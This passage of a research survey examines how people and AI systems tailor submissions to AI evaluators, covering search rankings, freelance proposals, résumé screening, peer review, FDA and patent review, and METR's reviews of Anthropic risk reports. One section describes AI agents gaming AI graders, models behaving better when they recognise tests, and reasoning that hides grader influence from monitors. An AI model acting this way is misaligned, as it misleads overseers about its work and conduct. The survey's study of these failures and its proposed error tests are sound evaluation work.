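Sites can be under strong pressure to adopt a method even when its average gain is small. If nine of ten sites adopt it and each gains a tenth of a place in the ranking, the remaining site loses nine tenths of a place. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore recommends testing each method at several levels of adoption, such as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and also measuring its effect on other sites.

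Sourirajan and colleagues ran a test of this kind in which up to four of the five pages were competitors' rewrites. Their own method lost effectiveness more slowly than the others. This helps its owner compete for the same space, but it does not give readers a better answer.

### Job proposals on Freelancer.com

A worse ranking costs a website some visitors. In hiring, a signal that loses its value can change who gets the job.

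In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for short jobs with a price and a brief proposal, like a cover letter. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. An LLM scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how well it addressed the particular job. Proposals that were nearly copies of another by the same worker received no points for customisation.

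Before ChatGPT, a customised proposal was useful evidence. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote more customised ones, and among those hired, each extra point on the customisation scale was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Applying took only about a minute and a half on average, including reading the job post.

In April 2023, the platform introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals from the tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT's release. Among the tool's users, those who spent more time on an application tended to score lower. The score also stopped predicting whether a hired worker would do the job well.

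Employers responded as the theory predicts. Galdin and Silbert estimated the price cut that would raise a worker's chance of being hired as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in customisation or reputation.

| | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average customisation score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of more customisation | $26 | $15 |
| Value of a better reputation on the platform | $28 | $46 |

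This is a comparison over time, so other changes may have contributed. Employers may have wanted different kinds of work, and the average job received 29 applications before ChatGPT's release and 63 after. The timing still supports the explanation, because the value of customisation began to fall soon after ChatGPT appeared and fell further once the platform had its own tool.

Galdin and Silbert could not directly observe whether employers hired less able people as a result. Instead, they estimated workers' abilities from the earlier data and simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they were at a disadvantage when employers relied more on price.

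These often-quoted figures are a forecast for an extreme case. Employers in the real market still valued customisation at $15, so proposals still had some value to them. The simulated economic loss was small, about 1% of the total benefit to workers and employers, because employers paid less for the less able workers they hired.

### Screening models that prefer AI-written résumés

An AI rewrite may also help candidates when an employer uses an LLM to screen applicants, because the screening model favors AI prose. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, using 2,245 résumés that people wrote before LLMs were common. Several LLMs each wrote a new version of the opening summary from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its summary with the human one and chose the stronger, without seeing the rest of the résumé or a job description.

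After adjusting for length, tone and other features of the writing, Xu and colleagues found that the larger models chose their own summaries more often than the human ones, by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, choosing its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. In a smaller comparison with human raters, the three models tested also tended to choose their own summaries when the raters thought the human one was better.

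Much of this may reflect a general preference for polished AI prose rather than "self-preference", since either would lead a model to choose its own summary over a human one. Comparing two AI-written summaries is the better test, and those results were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 16 points after the same adjustments, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own, and Llama 3.3 showed little preference either way. When human ratings were the measure of quality, none of the three had a statistically significant preference for its own work over another model's.

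If screening models favour only their own writing, an applicant has to guess which model the employer uses. If they favour AI writing in general, almost any capable chatbot will help, and applicants who write for themselves are at a disadvantage.

Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. A model chose four finalists from ten résumés, two for each of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and the other with a summary the model wrote. Résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The simulation included no real employers and no summaries from other models. The three screening models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

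### A model of authors, reviewers and editors

Authors can use AI to polish their papers, and peer reviewers can use it to avoid reading them. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) analyses both uses in one mathematical model, with illustrative numbers instead of data.

Each author chooses an amount of polish, a, which makes the paper look better to a reviewer without improving it. The editor accepts a fixed share of papers. If all authors add the same polish, everyone's chance of acceptance stays the same and the effort is wasted, but an author who polishes less than the others falls behind. If polish costs κa²/2, authors keep adding it until

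κa = Vβmh.

Here V is the value of a publication, β is how much polish impresses a reviewer, m is the share of reviewers who really read the paper, and h measures how crowded the field is near the acceptance cut-off.

The formula implies that waste increases when polish becomes easier to add. If an AI assistant halves κ, each author adds twice as much polish and spends twice as much on it in total, but has the same chance of acceptance as before.

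Reviewers in the model get some credit for a report that looks competent, even if a chatbot wrote it. When chatbot reports look poor, only conscientious people agree to review. Once the reports look good enough, everyone agrees to review, and most let a chatbot do the work. With the model's illustrative numbers, the share of reviewers who read the paper drops suddenly from all to one in eight.

Polish then impresses fewer readers, so authors put less effort into it and are better off. The editor has more willing reviewers but gets less information from them.

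Hakobyan advises editors to accept fewer papers before this point, which improves selection and discourages polishing. After it, they should instead detect and discard AI-written reports. Doing so gives real readers more influence, which increases the reward for polish and leaves authors worse off. Because the model excludes reforms that harm authors, editors must compensate them by accepting more papers.

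The model's weakest assumption is that AI-written reports are pure noise, unaffected by a paper's quality or polish. In the experiments on rewritten papers, rewording alone raised AI reviewers' scores. If chatbots respond to polish as much as people do, authors have no reason to polish less when reviewers stop reading, and the competition over polish could even get worse. AI scores also contain some information about quality, so the editor would lose less than the model predicts.

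The model also assumes a fixed number of authors, although easier writing brings in more papers. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) cites reports that the latest ACL submission cycle drew more than 17,000 papers, up from about 10,000 in the previous one. TMLR, a machine-learning journal, was receiving 500 submissions every 19 days instead of every 60. With too few reviewers for so many papers, decisions become noisier, which gives authors more reason to submit a careless paper in the hope that it will be accepted.

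### Who gains

People who can afford more computing can search longer for wording that works. To train their model, Sourirajan and colleagues tried up to 50 combinations of rewrites for each of about 40,000 cases and generated five answers per combination, up to ten million in total. *RLRF* (2025) describes another costly approach, training an LLM on the results of ranking competitions to write documents that win them.

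Kong and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a contest between large and small budgets. With all three search systems, CORE's repeated testing won first place at least 56 percentage points more often than simpler rewrites did. But the methods differed in more than budget, and Kong and colleagues did not test whether the simpler ones would catch up if given a larger one.

There is also evidence that AI helps people who used to lack help. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which job seekers who had algorithmic help with their résumés wrote better and were more likely to be hired. On Freelancer.com, workers who had never been hired there sent 21% of applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 13% before, but that does not mean more of them found work. In October 2025, the platform's writing tool required a membership of at least $10 a month.

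Newcomers may even be worse off if employers stop trusting proposals. A good proposal was one of the few ways a worker without a record could stand out. As employers came to value customisation less, they valued reputation much more, and a chatbot can't give a newcomer a reputation. Galdin and Silbert did not test whether newcomers' chances fell for this reason.

The effect of wider access therefore probably depends on how many people already have an assistant. The first people to get one gain at the expense of those without one. Once nearly everyone has one, the advantage is likely to go to people with an established reputation or the means to search harder, while the few who still write alone fall behind. None of these studies followed one group of applicants or authors through the whole process.

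### Whether everyone will write alike

Many researchers expect writing to become more uniform. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) warns that authors who copy winning documents make the collection more alike, and that authors who suspect reviewers of using LLMs have a reason to write for those models. Xu and colleagues fear a "lock-in" effect, in which the dominant models' style spreads through the applicant pool over repeated rounds of hiring. They simulated only single rounds, so they have not tested this prediction.

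The measured results on whether work becomes more alike are mixed. Documents converged in the ranking competitions, where every author could see the winner's text, and AI rewriting made research papers somewhat more alike. But on Freelancer.com, customisation scores became more varied after ChatGPT's release, with the standard deviation rising from 3.0 to 4.6. A mixture of AI users and non-users could explain some of that increase, but even among proposals from the platform's own AI tool, the standard deviation was 3.6, higher than the original 3.0.

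The score measures how well a proposal fits the job, so two proposals could score differently and still sound the same. Even so, the result shows that a signal can lose its value while proposals still differ on it. Employers could still tell a customised proposal from a generic one, but the difference no longer helped them predict who would do the job well.

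## Regulators, auditors and AI overseers as the evaluator

A regulator that approves an unsafe drug may injure people, whereas a conference that accepts a weak paper wastes its readers' time and an employer who hires the wrong programmer loses some money. Regulators also rely heavily on evidence that companies collect themselves, so a company often knows about problems that the regulator can't see.

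The stakes determine how much tailoring an evaluator can tolerate. Suppose a wrong approval does L times as much harm as a right one does good, and let p be the probability that a product is unsafe. Approval does more good than harm on average only if

pL < 1 − p, or p < 1/(1 + L).

For a conference, L might be about 1, so accepting a paper makes sense whenever it is more likely to be good than bad. If L is 99, accepting makes sense only when p is below 1%.

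Suppose that 10% of products are unsafe, and that reviewers who only read the documents approve 90% of safe products and 5% of unsafe ones. About 0.6% of approved products are then unsafe, which is within the 1% limit. If tailoring raises the approval rate for unsafe products from 5% to 20%, 2.4% of approved products are unsafe. A conference could ignore that change, but this regulator would need a second check, such as an inspection, that catches about 60% of the unsafe products that pass the document review. These numbers are invented, and the real effect of tailoring on regulators is unknown.

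Withholding information from the evaluator can also count as tailoring. Even if the product stays the same, an assistant can do harm by dropping an unfavourable test result from the safety submission. A simulated evaluator that sees only the draft may not detect the omission, and the predicted score will probably rise. Restoring the result would make the submission more honest but lower its score.

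### Drug applications

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Elsa, an LLM assistant for its staff, in June 2025. At the launch, the FDA said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans, shorten scientific evaluations and choose inspection targets. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that some employees called the tool accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers.

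In *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, a law-firm memo on a conference where FDA officials spoke, Turow (2026) reports that manufacturers are building AI tools to analyse their submissions before filing. The officials told companies to prepare for the agency to apply AI to their submissions. Turow advises companies to find the issues an AI tool would probably flag and deal with them first, which is a form of pre-screening.

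Companies and regulators use AI in the most similar ways in drug advertising. Some companies already have AI review their promotional material. The FDA had said publicly that it did not use AI for enforcement letters, but officials at the conference acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about promotional claims. A company that checks an advertisement this way might improve it by removing a misleading claim, or might change only the words that triggered the flag and leave the misleading impression in place.

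A company can't test drafts on Elsa, because the tool is internal to the FDA. It can give a commercial LLM the FDA's guidance and published reviews of earlier drugs, but the LLM's feedback may be a poor guide to which edits Elsa would favour, since AI evaluators that rank research papers similarly can still disagree about revisions. Elsa also changes over time. The law firm Fox Rothschild notes that it switched to a different underlying model in March 2026.

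People outside the FDA know little about the quirks of Elsa, its AI tool. Drug Discovery News quotes someone who looked for information on how the FDA validated Elsa and found little. Turow has since described an automated framework that checks LLM outputs against the agency's datasets.

Steven Musser, an FDA associate commissioner, warned at the conference that AI does not judge the quality of scientific evidence. It might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without accounting for which studies were better. A reviewer who relied on such a count could overrate a long list of weak studies.

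Most of the published advice is about improving submissions. Fox Rothschild suggests using terms consistently, tightening cross-references and making sure each conclusion can be traced to its data. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, also expects the FDA's new tools to make consistency and traceability more valuable. These changes also help human reviewers and make unsupported conclusions easier to spot. Turow reports no case of a company tailoring a submission to Elsa, so this remains a possibility inferred from how the tools work.

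The FDA can also check things that a conference can't. It normally receives data on individual trial participants, so its reviewers can rerun a company's analyses. It inspects factories and trial sites too, and rewording an application does not change what inspectors find there.

AI now has some influence on where inspectors look. Turow describes a pilot, announced in May 2026, that uses AI to pick low-risk facilities for a one-day inspection. If a company's documents can affect that choice, tailoring them to the AI could weaken the inspections that are supposed to catch such tailoring. Musser said that an inspection driven entirely by AI remains theoretical.

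### Patent applications

The US Patent and Trademark Office has let some applicants see part of the evaluation in advance. In its ASAP! pilot, an automated tool searches for prior art before a human examiner starts work. Prior art means earlier patents and publications that may show an invention isn't new. The applicant receives a ranked list of up to 10 documents, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Will Launch Pilot to Evaluate Results of New AI Search Tool* (2025). The applicant doesn't have to respond but may amend the application, postpone its examination or abandon it.

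The pilot began in October 2025. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Announces Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025) gives its planned size as 1,600 applications, about 200 for each of the office's technology centres. The office extended the closing date from April 20 to June 1, 2026, to attract more participants, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026).

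These applicants don't need to simulate the search, because the tool belongs to the real evaluator. It gives them a list of earlier patents, which they can check by reading the patents. The list has no score, and applicants can't keep querying the tool with new wording until it returns an empty list.

Suppose an application claims every folding bicycle with an electric motor, and the list includes an older patent for one. The applicant could narrow the claim to a new kind of hinge, which would improve the application because the claim would then cover only what is new. This fits the office's aim of putting applications "in better condition for examination", as quoted in National Law Review. The applicant could instead rename the bicycle a "pedal-driven transport device" in the hope that later searches will miss the older patent. That would be tailoring, and it would probably achieve little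 because the office already has the list.

Patent applicants also have less to hide than drug companies, since most prior art is public and US law requires them to disclose any relevant prior art they know about. S&P Global (2025) reports a worry among patent attorneys that efficiency could reduce transparency, but this concerns the patent office's conduct rather than the applicants'.

### AI developers' risk reports

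Information is much less equal when AI companies report on their own models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviews some of these reports. Its reviews offer a rare view of what an outside evaluator learns from evidence the public can't see, though they aren't pre-screening, because they come from METR itself rather than a simulation of it.

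METR has had some private evidence from the start. Anthropic provided internal materials, written answers and staff interviews for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a later review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

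In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the risk from AI that greatly speeds up AI research without fully automating it.

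METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field. A better draft could have fixed the miscount and made the argument more rigorous, but it could not have replaced METR's tests.

METR reviewed the report it originally received, and then the corrections Anthropic planned to make. It published both reviews and recommended that readers use the first. Publishing both lets readers see what Anthropic got wrong before it received METR's comments.

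*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) shows more directly how withheld evidence can matter. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their subject was misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

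Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report, or an AI model simulating METR from it, could not have corrected for the omission. Anthropic may not have been trying to mislead, since its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

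The reviewers were not fully independent of Anthropic either, because it could redact their text or veto its publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication review.

An evaluator can also depend on the developer for most of its evidence. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and scores on 212 benchmarks. METR had ten business days of access to the model and ran only a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

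Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, to narrow the gap between what the company and its evaluators know. The first results came in November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

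Readers still can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Even with that evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers remained quite uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

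These reviews covered different questions and models, so comparing them can't show how much each increase in access helped. Measuring that would require two teams to review the same report, one with only the public version and one with full access.

### External audits due to begin

In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the deadlines that followed, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

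How easily a company could tailor its evidence will depend on the terms of the audit, which are still unclear. An auditor who can search internal records is harder to satisfy with good wording than one who reads a summary. An auditor who checks only whether a company meets its own internal standards would be using a proxy the company chose. Because each company hires its auditor, it could favour a lenient one, and an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason not to surprise the client. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company, which removes one conflict of interest, but the company would still choose the evaluator.

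A developer could also use published reviews to simulate an auditor. METR's reviews of Anthropic are too few to fit a model to, but a developer could include them in a prompt and ask for likely objections to a draft. This might have caught the miscounted survey answer. It might equally show the developer which weak claims an auditor would let pass.

### AI agents whose work other models grade

The submitter can also be an AI model, because developers often train models to score well with AI graders. As in the rubric experiment described earlier, scores can rise while other qualities get worse. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so this can happen even if the model never reasons about the grader.

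More capable models can reason about who will judge their work and how. This is often harmless and may improve the work, just as a student who asks what the examiner is looking for may write a better essay. It becomes tailoring when the model makes the work look right to the grader instead of making it right. A coding agent that expects a grader to read only its summary, for example, might write a confident summary of a program that doesn't run.

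A related problem affects safety tests. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use, so good results may be weak evidence of its ordinary behaviour. In its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) thought that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the evidence that it was well aligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

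Experts can disagree about why a model's behavior in tests improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both found newer Claude models better behaved in tests than Mythos 5, but disagreed on whether the cause was better training or awareness of the tests.

How much a new model has improved on an old one depends on how many of the tests it recognises. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old model misbehaves in 10% of tests and never recognises them, while the new one misbehaves in 2%. If the new model recognises half of the tests and always behaves well in those, it misbehaves in 4% of the rest, which is still a clear improvement. If it recognises 80% of them, it misbehaves in 10% of the rest, so it is no better than the old model when it doesn't know it is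 being tested.

Researchers can look for signs of this in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. But training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in August that models' reasoning had been exposed to grading pressure. A model whose reasoning affects its grade could learn to mention the grader less often while being just as influenced by it, so the absence of such mentions is weaker evidence that the grader has no influence.

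This also matters when ordinary users pre-screen their work. An assistant trained with AI graders may already be good at pleasing them, and a user who asks it to raise a predicted score is asking it to do that again. It is not known whether such training makes assistants tailor work to the evaluator instead of improving it.

### How well established the main claims are

| Claim | Status | Basis |
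|---|---|---|
| Regulators and the companies they regulate both use AI on submissions | Demonstrated | Turow's account of the FDA conference |
| Withheld evidence can change an outside evaluator's judgement | Demonstrated | Jurkovic and colleagues' view of Anthropic's monitoring |
| Training against an AI-judged rubric can raise scores at the expense of other qualities | Demonstrated | An experiment on language models |
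| Rewording a submission could sway a regulator's AI tool | Plausible by analogy | Rewording raised AI reviewers' scores for research papers |
| A simulated auditor could find real faults in a risk report | Plausible by analogy | AI tools found real errors in research papers |
| Tailored submissions lead regulators to approve unsafe products | Untested | No comparison of tailored and untailored submissions |
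| Training by AI graders makes assistants more likely to tailor users' work | Untested | No comparison of assistants trained in different ways |

The FDA could test the effect of rewording without putting patients at risk. It could take old applications for drugs that later proved harmful, revise only their presentation, and compare how often Elsa's summaries of the original and revised versions mention the known safety problem.

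## How to design evaluators and assistants that reward improvement

An evaluator rewards improvement if its scores rise when the work gets better and stay the same when only the presentation changes. Designers have to test for both. For example, changes in presentation wouldn't affect the scores of an evaluator that gave every paper a 6, but better research wouldn't raise them either.

A rewording test checks whether scores systematically rise when authors change only how a paper presents its findings. Yang and colleagues propose passing this test as a condition for automating peer review, though they accept that reviewers may give credit for clearer writing. On a form like ICLR's, that credit belongs in the presentation rating, so the test should use the ratings for merit, such as soundness and contribution.

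Researchers can test whether an evaluator responds to substance by planting errors in sound papers, which should lower merit scores, or by repairing flawed papers, which should raise them.

### A worked example

Suppose a conference picks 100 papers that an AI reviewer scored low. It prepares three altered versions of each, then has the reviewer score those versions and rescore the original. The table gives invented average changes in the merit score on a 10-point scale.

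| Version | Change from first score | Change minus re-review change |
|---|---|---|
| Original, reviewed again | +0.3 | 0 |
| Reworded, same evidence | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Serious error planted | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| New experiment that answers a valid criticism | +0.7 | +0.4 |

The unedited papers gained 0.3 points through regression to the mean. Subtracting that gain from the other rows leaves the effect of the edits. Without the subtraction, the planted error would look almost harmless.

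If the gap between an edited paper's score and its re-review score has a standard deviation of 1 point, each adjusted average is accurate to within about 0.2 points. This reviewer passes the error test because the planted error lowered scores and the new experiment raised them. But it fails the rewording test because rewording raised merit scores by 0.6 points, at least as much as the experiment did.

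The rewording should be as thorough as a determined author's. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, repeated revision raised scores about four times as much as a single rewrite, so an evaluator that withstands one rewrite may still fail after many.

### What planted errors have shown

*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) reports an error test on 60 recent papers in machine learning and related fields. Three Claude models reviewed each paper as posted and in four altered versions, scoring each version from 0 to 100. When five numbers in the text were wrong, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points.

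A small penalty is defensible here, because correct values remained elsewhere in the paper and a reviewer might treat the wrong ones as typing errors. The penalties were harder to defend when the researchers removed the experiments section and every table. The score fell by about 6 points with Opus 5.5, by 2.5 with Sonnet 5.5, and not at all with Haiku 5.5.

Two reviews of the same unchanged paper typically differed by 3.8 to 4.8 points with Haiku and Sonnet. This difference can go in either direction, so it can't be subtracted like the re-review change in the worked example. An average drop of 3 points over 60 papers can still be real, but an author with one paper could not tell a 3-point drop from noise.

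Yang and colleagues' search over wording raised scores by about 13% of the available range, while five false numbers lowered scores by at most 3.5%. The two experiments used different models, scales and amounts of effort, so the comparison is rough. Still, an author who watched only the score would conclude that wording matters more than correct numbers.

An evaluator can't penalise an error it misses. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that measures whether reviews identify planted errors. An LLM mapped how the claims and evidence in each of 257 papers depended on one another. The researchers then planted 1,164 contradictions, one per copy of a paper, at different distances from the paper's main claims. Errors closer to a main claim count as more serious.

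The researchers' own reviewing system outlines a paper, takes detailed critical notes on it, and then writes the review. With four reviews per paper, it caught more than 70% of the contradictions of a main claim, about four times as many as the next best system. Part of that lead came from the underlying Claude model, since a simpler system also improved considerably when it used the same model. Every system tended to catch fewer of the less serious errors.

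Real errors were harder to find. On papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv because of a mistake, the same system raised a similar concern for 26% and matched the stated reason for 16%. Planted contradictions may be easier to notice because they can read oddly. Human raters thought 34% of a sample of 50 did not follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences.

The benchmark records whether the review mentions the error, but not whether the score falls. Nguyen and Bagci's results show why a full error test needs to check both.

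AI reviewers are particularly weak at noticing missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it. The best system caught 71. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were deletions. One removed the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion. An AI reviewer may therefore be unlikely to notice when an author tailors a paper by leaving out an unfavourable result.

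An evaluator could also score well on an error test by flagging everything as an error. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, checked for this by having twelve systems review clean copies of 30 papers as well as copies with 357 planted errors. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. PaperReview.ai, which they tested only on astrophysics papers, found 40.7% of the errors there, while GPT-5.5 with a one-sentence prompt found 60.5%. Astrophysics is outside the field where PaperReview.ai's developers expect it to work best, but an author who wants to find errors may do better with an ordinary chatbot.

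### Safeguards and their costs

Conferences and toolmakers can add several safeguards to an evaluator that fails either test.

| Safeguard | Main cost | How it can fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out evaluator | A review by another judge | It shares quirks with the first judge or overlooks real repairs | Tested in experiments |
| Varied reviewers | More comments to sort through | A quirk common to all of them survives | Tested for finding errors |
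| Limit on queries | Fewer chances to check a repair | Authors use another model | In use, but effect on tailoring unmeasured |
| Checks of data and code | Access to files and time to set up | False data pass | Tested on planted errors |
| Human judgement | Experts' time | Noise, bold wording, undisclosed use of AI | Not tested on tailored papers |

A held-out evaluator can reveal gains that depend on one judge's quirks, but it may miss improvements. In another part of their study, Nguyen and Bagci had AI agents revise papers that contained planted errors, then had a new AI reviewer score the results. Papers with about three errors left averaged 27.0 out of 100, and papers with none averaged 26.9 to 27.5. If the author consults a held-out evaluator after every round, it is no longer held out, so it should score only the final version.

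Varied reviewers are good at finding errors. In Litvak's test, pooling the general-purpose models raised the number caught from 71 to 91, and adding two commercial tools raised it to 93. Running the same model three times found no more errors. The nine general-purpose set-ups in Litvak's price list would together cost about $2 a paper, but they made about 320 comments per paper, many presumably duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many were wrong.

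Using a variety of reviewers helps less with scoring than with finding errors. Only one reviewer has to spot a false theorem to expose it, but averaging scores doesn't remove a quirk that all the reviewers share.

Limiting queries reduces the gain from picking the luckiest or best-tailored draft. In the earlier example with 20 equally good abstracts, choosing the top scorer raised the predicted score by 1.32 points on average; with three abstracts, the gain would be 0.60. But the limit also reduces gains from better drafts by the same proportion. An author who has repaired a proof may have no query left to check the repair. Google's Paper Assistant Tool allowed one run per paper at ICML, but such a limit can't stop an author from switching to a commercial chatbot.

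### Checking numbers against the data

Checks of data and code are harder to satisfy by changing the wording. Nguyen and Bagci built such a check for AI agents that write papers. For each number the agent types, it must also write a few lines of code that calculate the number from the raw data. A program reruns the code and reports any mismatch.

The researchers planted 138 errors in 24 papers, mostly errors that favoured the paper's own method, and had an agent revise each paper in response to an AI review. An average of 3.1 errors per paper remained when the agent had no checking program, and 3.0 remained when it could choose whether to run one. None remained when the program ran automatically after every edit, though this took 8.7 steps per paper instead of 7.1.

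Even when the researchers told the agent not to weaken the paper's headline findings, it corrected every favourable error once the program had reported the mismatch. Someone else had planted these errors, though, and an agent might behave differently with a false result it had invented itself.

The method can't establish that the raw data are genuine. The code may also calculate the wrong quantity, so a person still has to compare the calculation with the claim. In one case, the code counted 14 data series, but the sentence referred to 12 distinct ones.

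Zubeldia and colleagues found that tools also help reviewers. On astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% of numerical errors from reading alone and 91% when it could run code and use other tools. A system that retrieved and read the cited papers caught 47% of citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. This advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, possibly because the models already knew that literature.

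### What to publish and what to keep secret

Published criteria help both honest authors and those who tailor their work to look good to the evaluator. If a conference announces that it values repeated experiments, some authors will run more of them and others will describe a single run more impressively. Keeping the criteria secret hinders both groups, but it favours insiders, and the secret may not last, as search companies found with their ranking formulas.

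Whether a conference should publish a criterion depends on how easily an author can imitate what it rewards, which is the point of Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition. A conference can safely publish a rule that asks for the results and code of ten runs, because the easiest honest way to meet it is to do the runs. Authors can more easily tailor a paper to a rule that asks for "a compelling case for significance" without improving the work.

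Litvak writes that publishing the planted errors "kills" the benchmark's usefulness, but published them anyway because other researchers can easily plant new ones in ten new papers. A conference could publish its criteria and its reviewer's test results but keep the next set of planted errors private. It could also choose at random among several reviewing models, so that authors can't be sure which one to practise against. Random selection is untested, and it would achieve little if the models share most of their quirks.

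### What an assistant should show the user

An assistant can show a predicted score, a list of specific faults, or both. Nguyen and Bagci's experiment is evidence for showing the list, because the reviews usually quoted the numbers that were wrong, while the scores hardly changed. An author could have used the comments to correct the paper but would have had little reason to do so from the score alone.

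Even when the score is hidden, an author can tailor a paper to the evaluator by revising until the complaints become milder. It therefore helps if each complaint points to something the author can check, such as the step where a proof fails or the table that contradicts the text.

The assistant could also label its edits, and useful labels would need to distinguish changes to wording, claims and evidence. Yang and colleagues' division between text that may change and evidence that may not is a starting point. Software can detect a changed table by comparing two files, but a changed claim is harder to detect, and an LLM that assigned the labels would make mistakes. It is not known whether labels would lead authors to reject more tailoring.

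Assistants have an advantage over reviewers because they can ask the author about things the paper leaves out. A reviewer may not notice that a statement about unreported measures is missing, but an assistant with a checklist can ask every author whether they took any measures they do not report. This depends on an honest answer, though it would help authors who had forgotten to mention them.

Uncertainty in the scores is harder to handle. If two reviews of the same draft typically differ by 4 points out of 100, an assistant that presents a 2-point rise as progress will mislead its user. It could review each version several times and report a tie unless the difference is larger than the noise. But averaging reviews also makes tailoring a draft to the evaluator more effective, as the example with 20 abstracts showed. The assistant could avoid some of this problem by showing a range of scores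 and a list of faults without ranking the drafts.

Assistants should also refuse to invent results. The number-checking experiment suggests that developers should not rely on instructions alone, since the agent left about as many errors when the check was optional as when there was no check. Results with the optional check varied between models, but the automatic check removed every planted error with all three models.

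Companies may have a commercial reason to make their tools less demanding. In Teo and colleagues' user study, researchers who found the AI's review harsher tended to rate it less helpful and to be less inclined to use it again. The correlations were weak, at about −0.3, and came from only 38 sessions.

### One comment, several responses

Suppose a paper says that a program detects pneumonia in chest X-rays "across hospitals", and the simulated evaluator objects that the authors used only two datasets, each from one hospital. An assistant could respond in several ways.

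| Response | Label | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Test the program on a third hospital's data and report the result | Evidence | Improves |
| Limit the claim to the two hospitals | Claim | Improves |
| Explain that one hospital treats children and the other adults, if true | Wording, with a relevant fact | Improves slightly |
| Call the datasets "complementary" without giving a reason | Wording | Unchanged |
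| Describe a third test that nobody ran | False evidence | Worsens |

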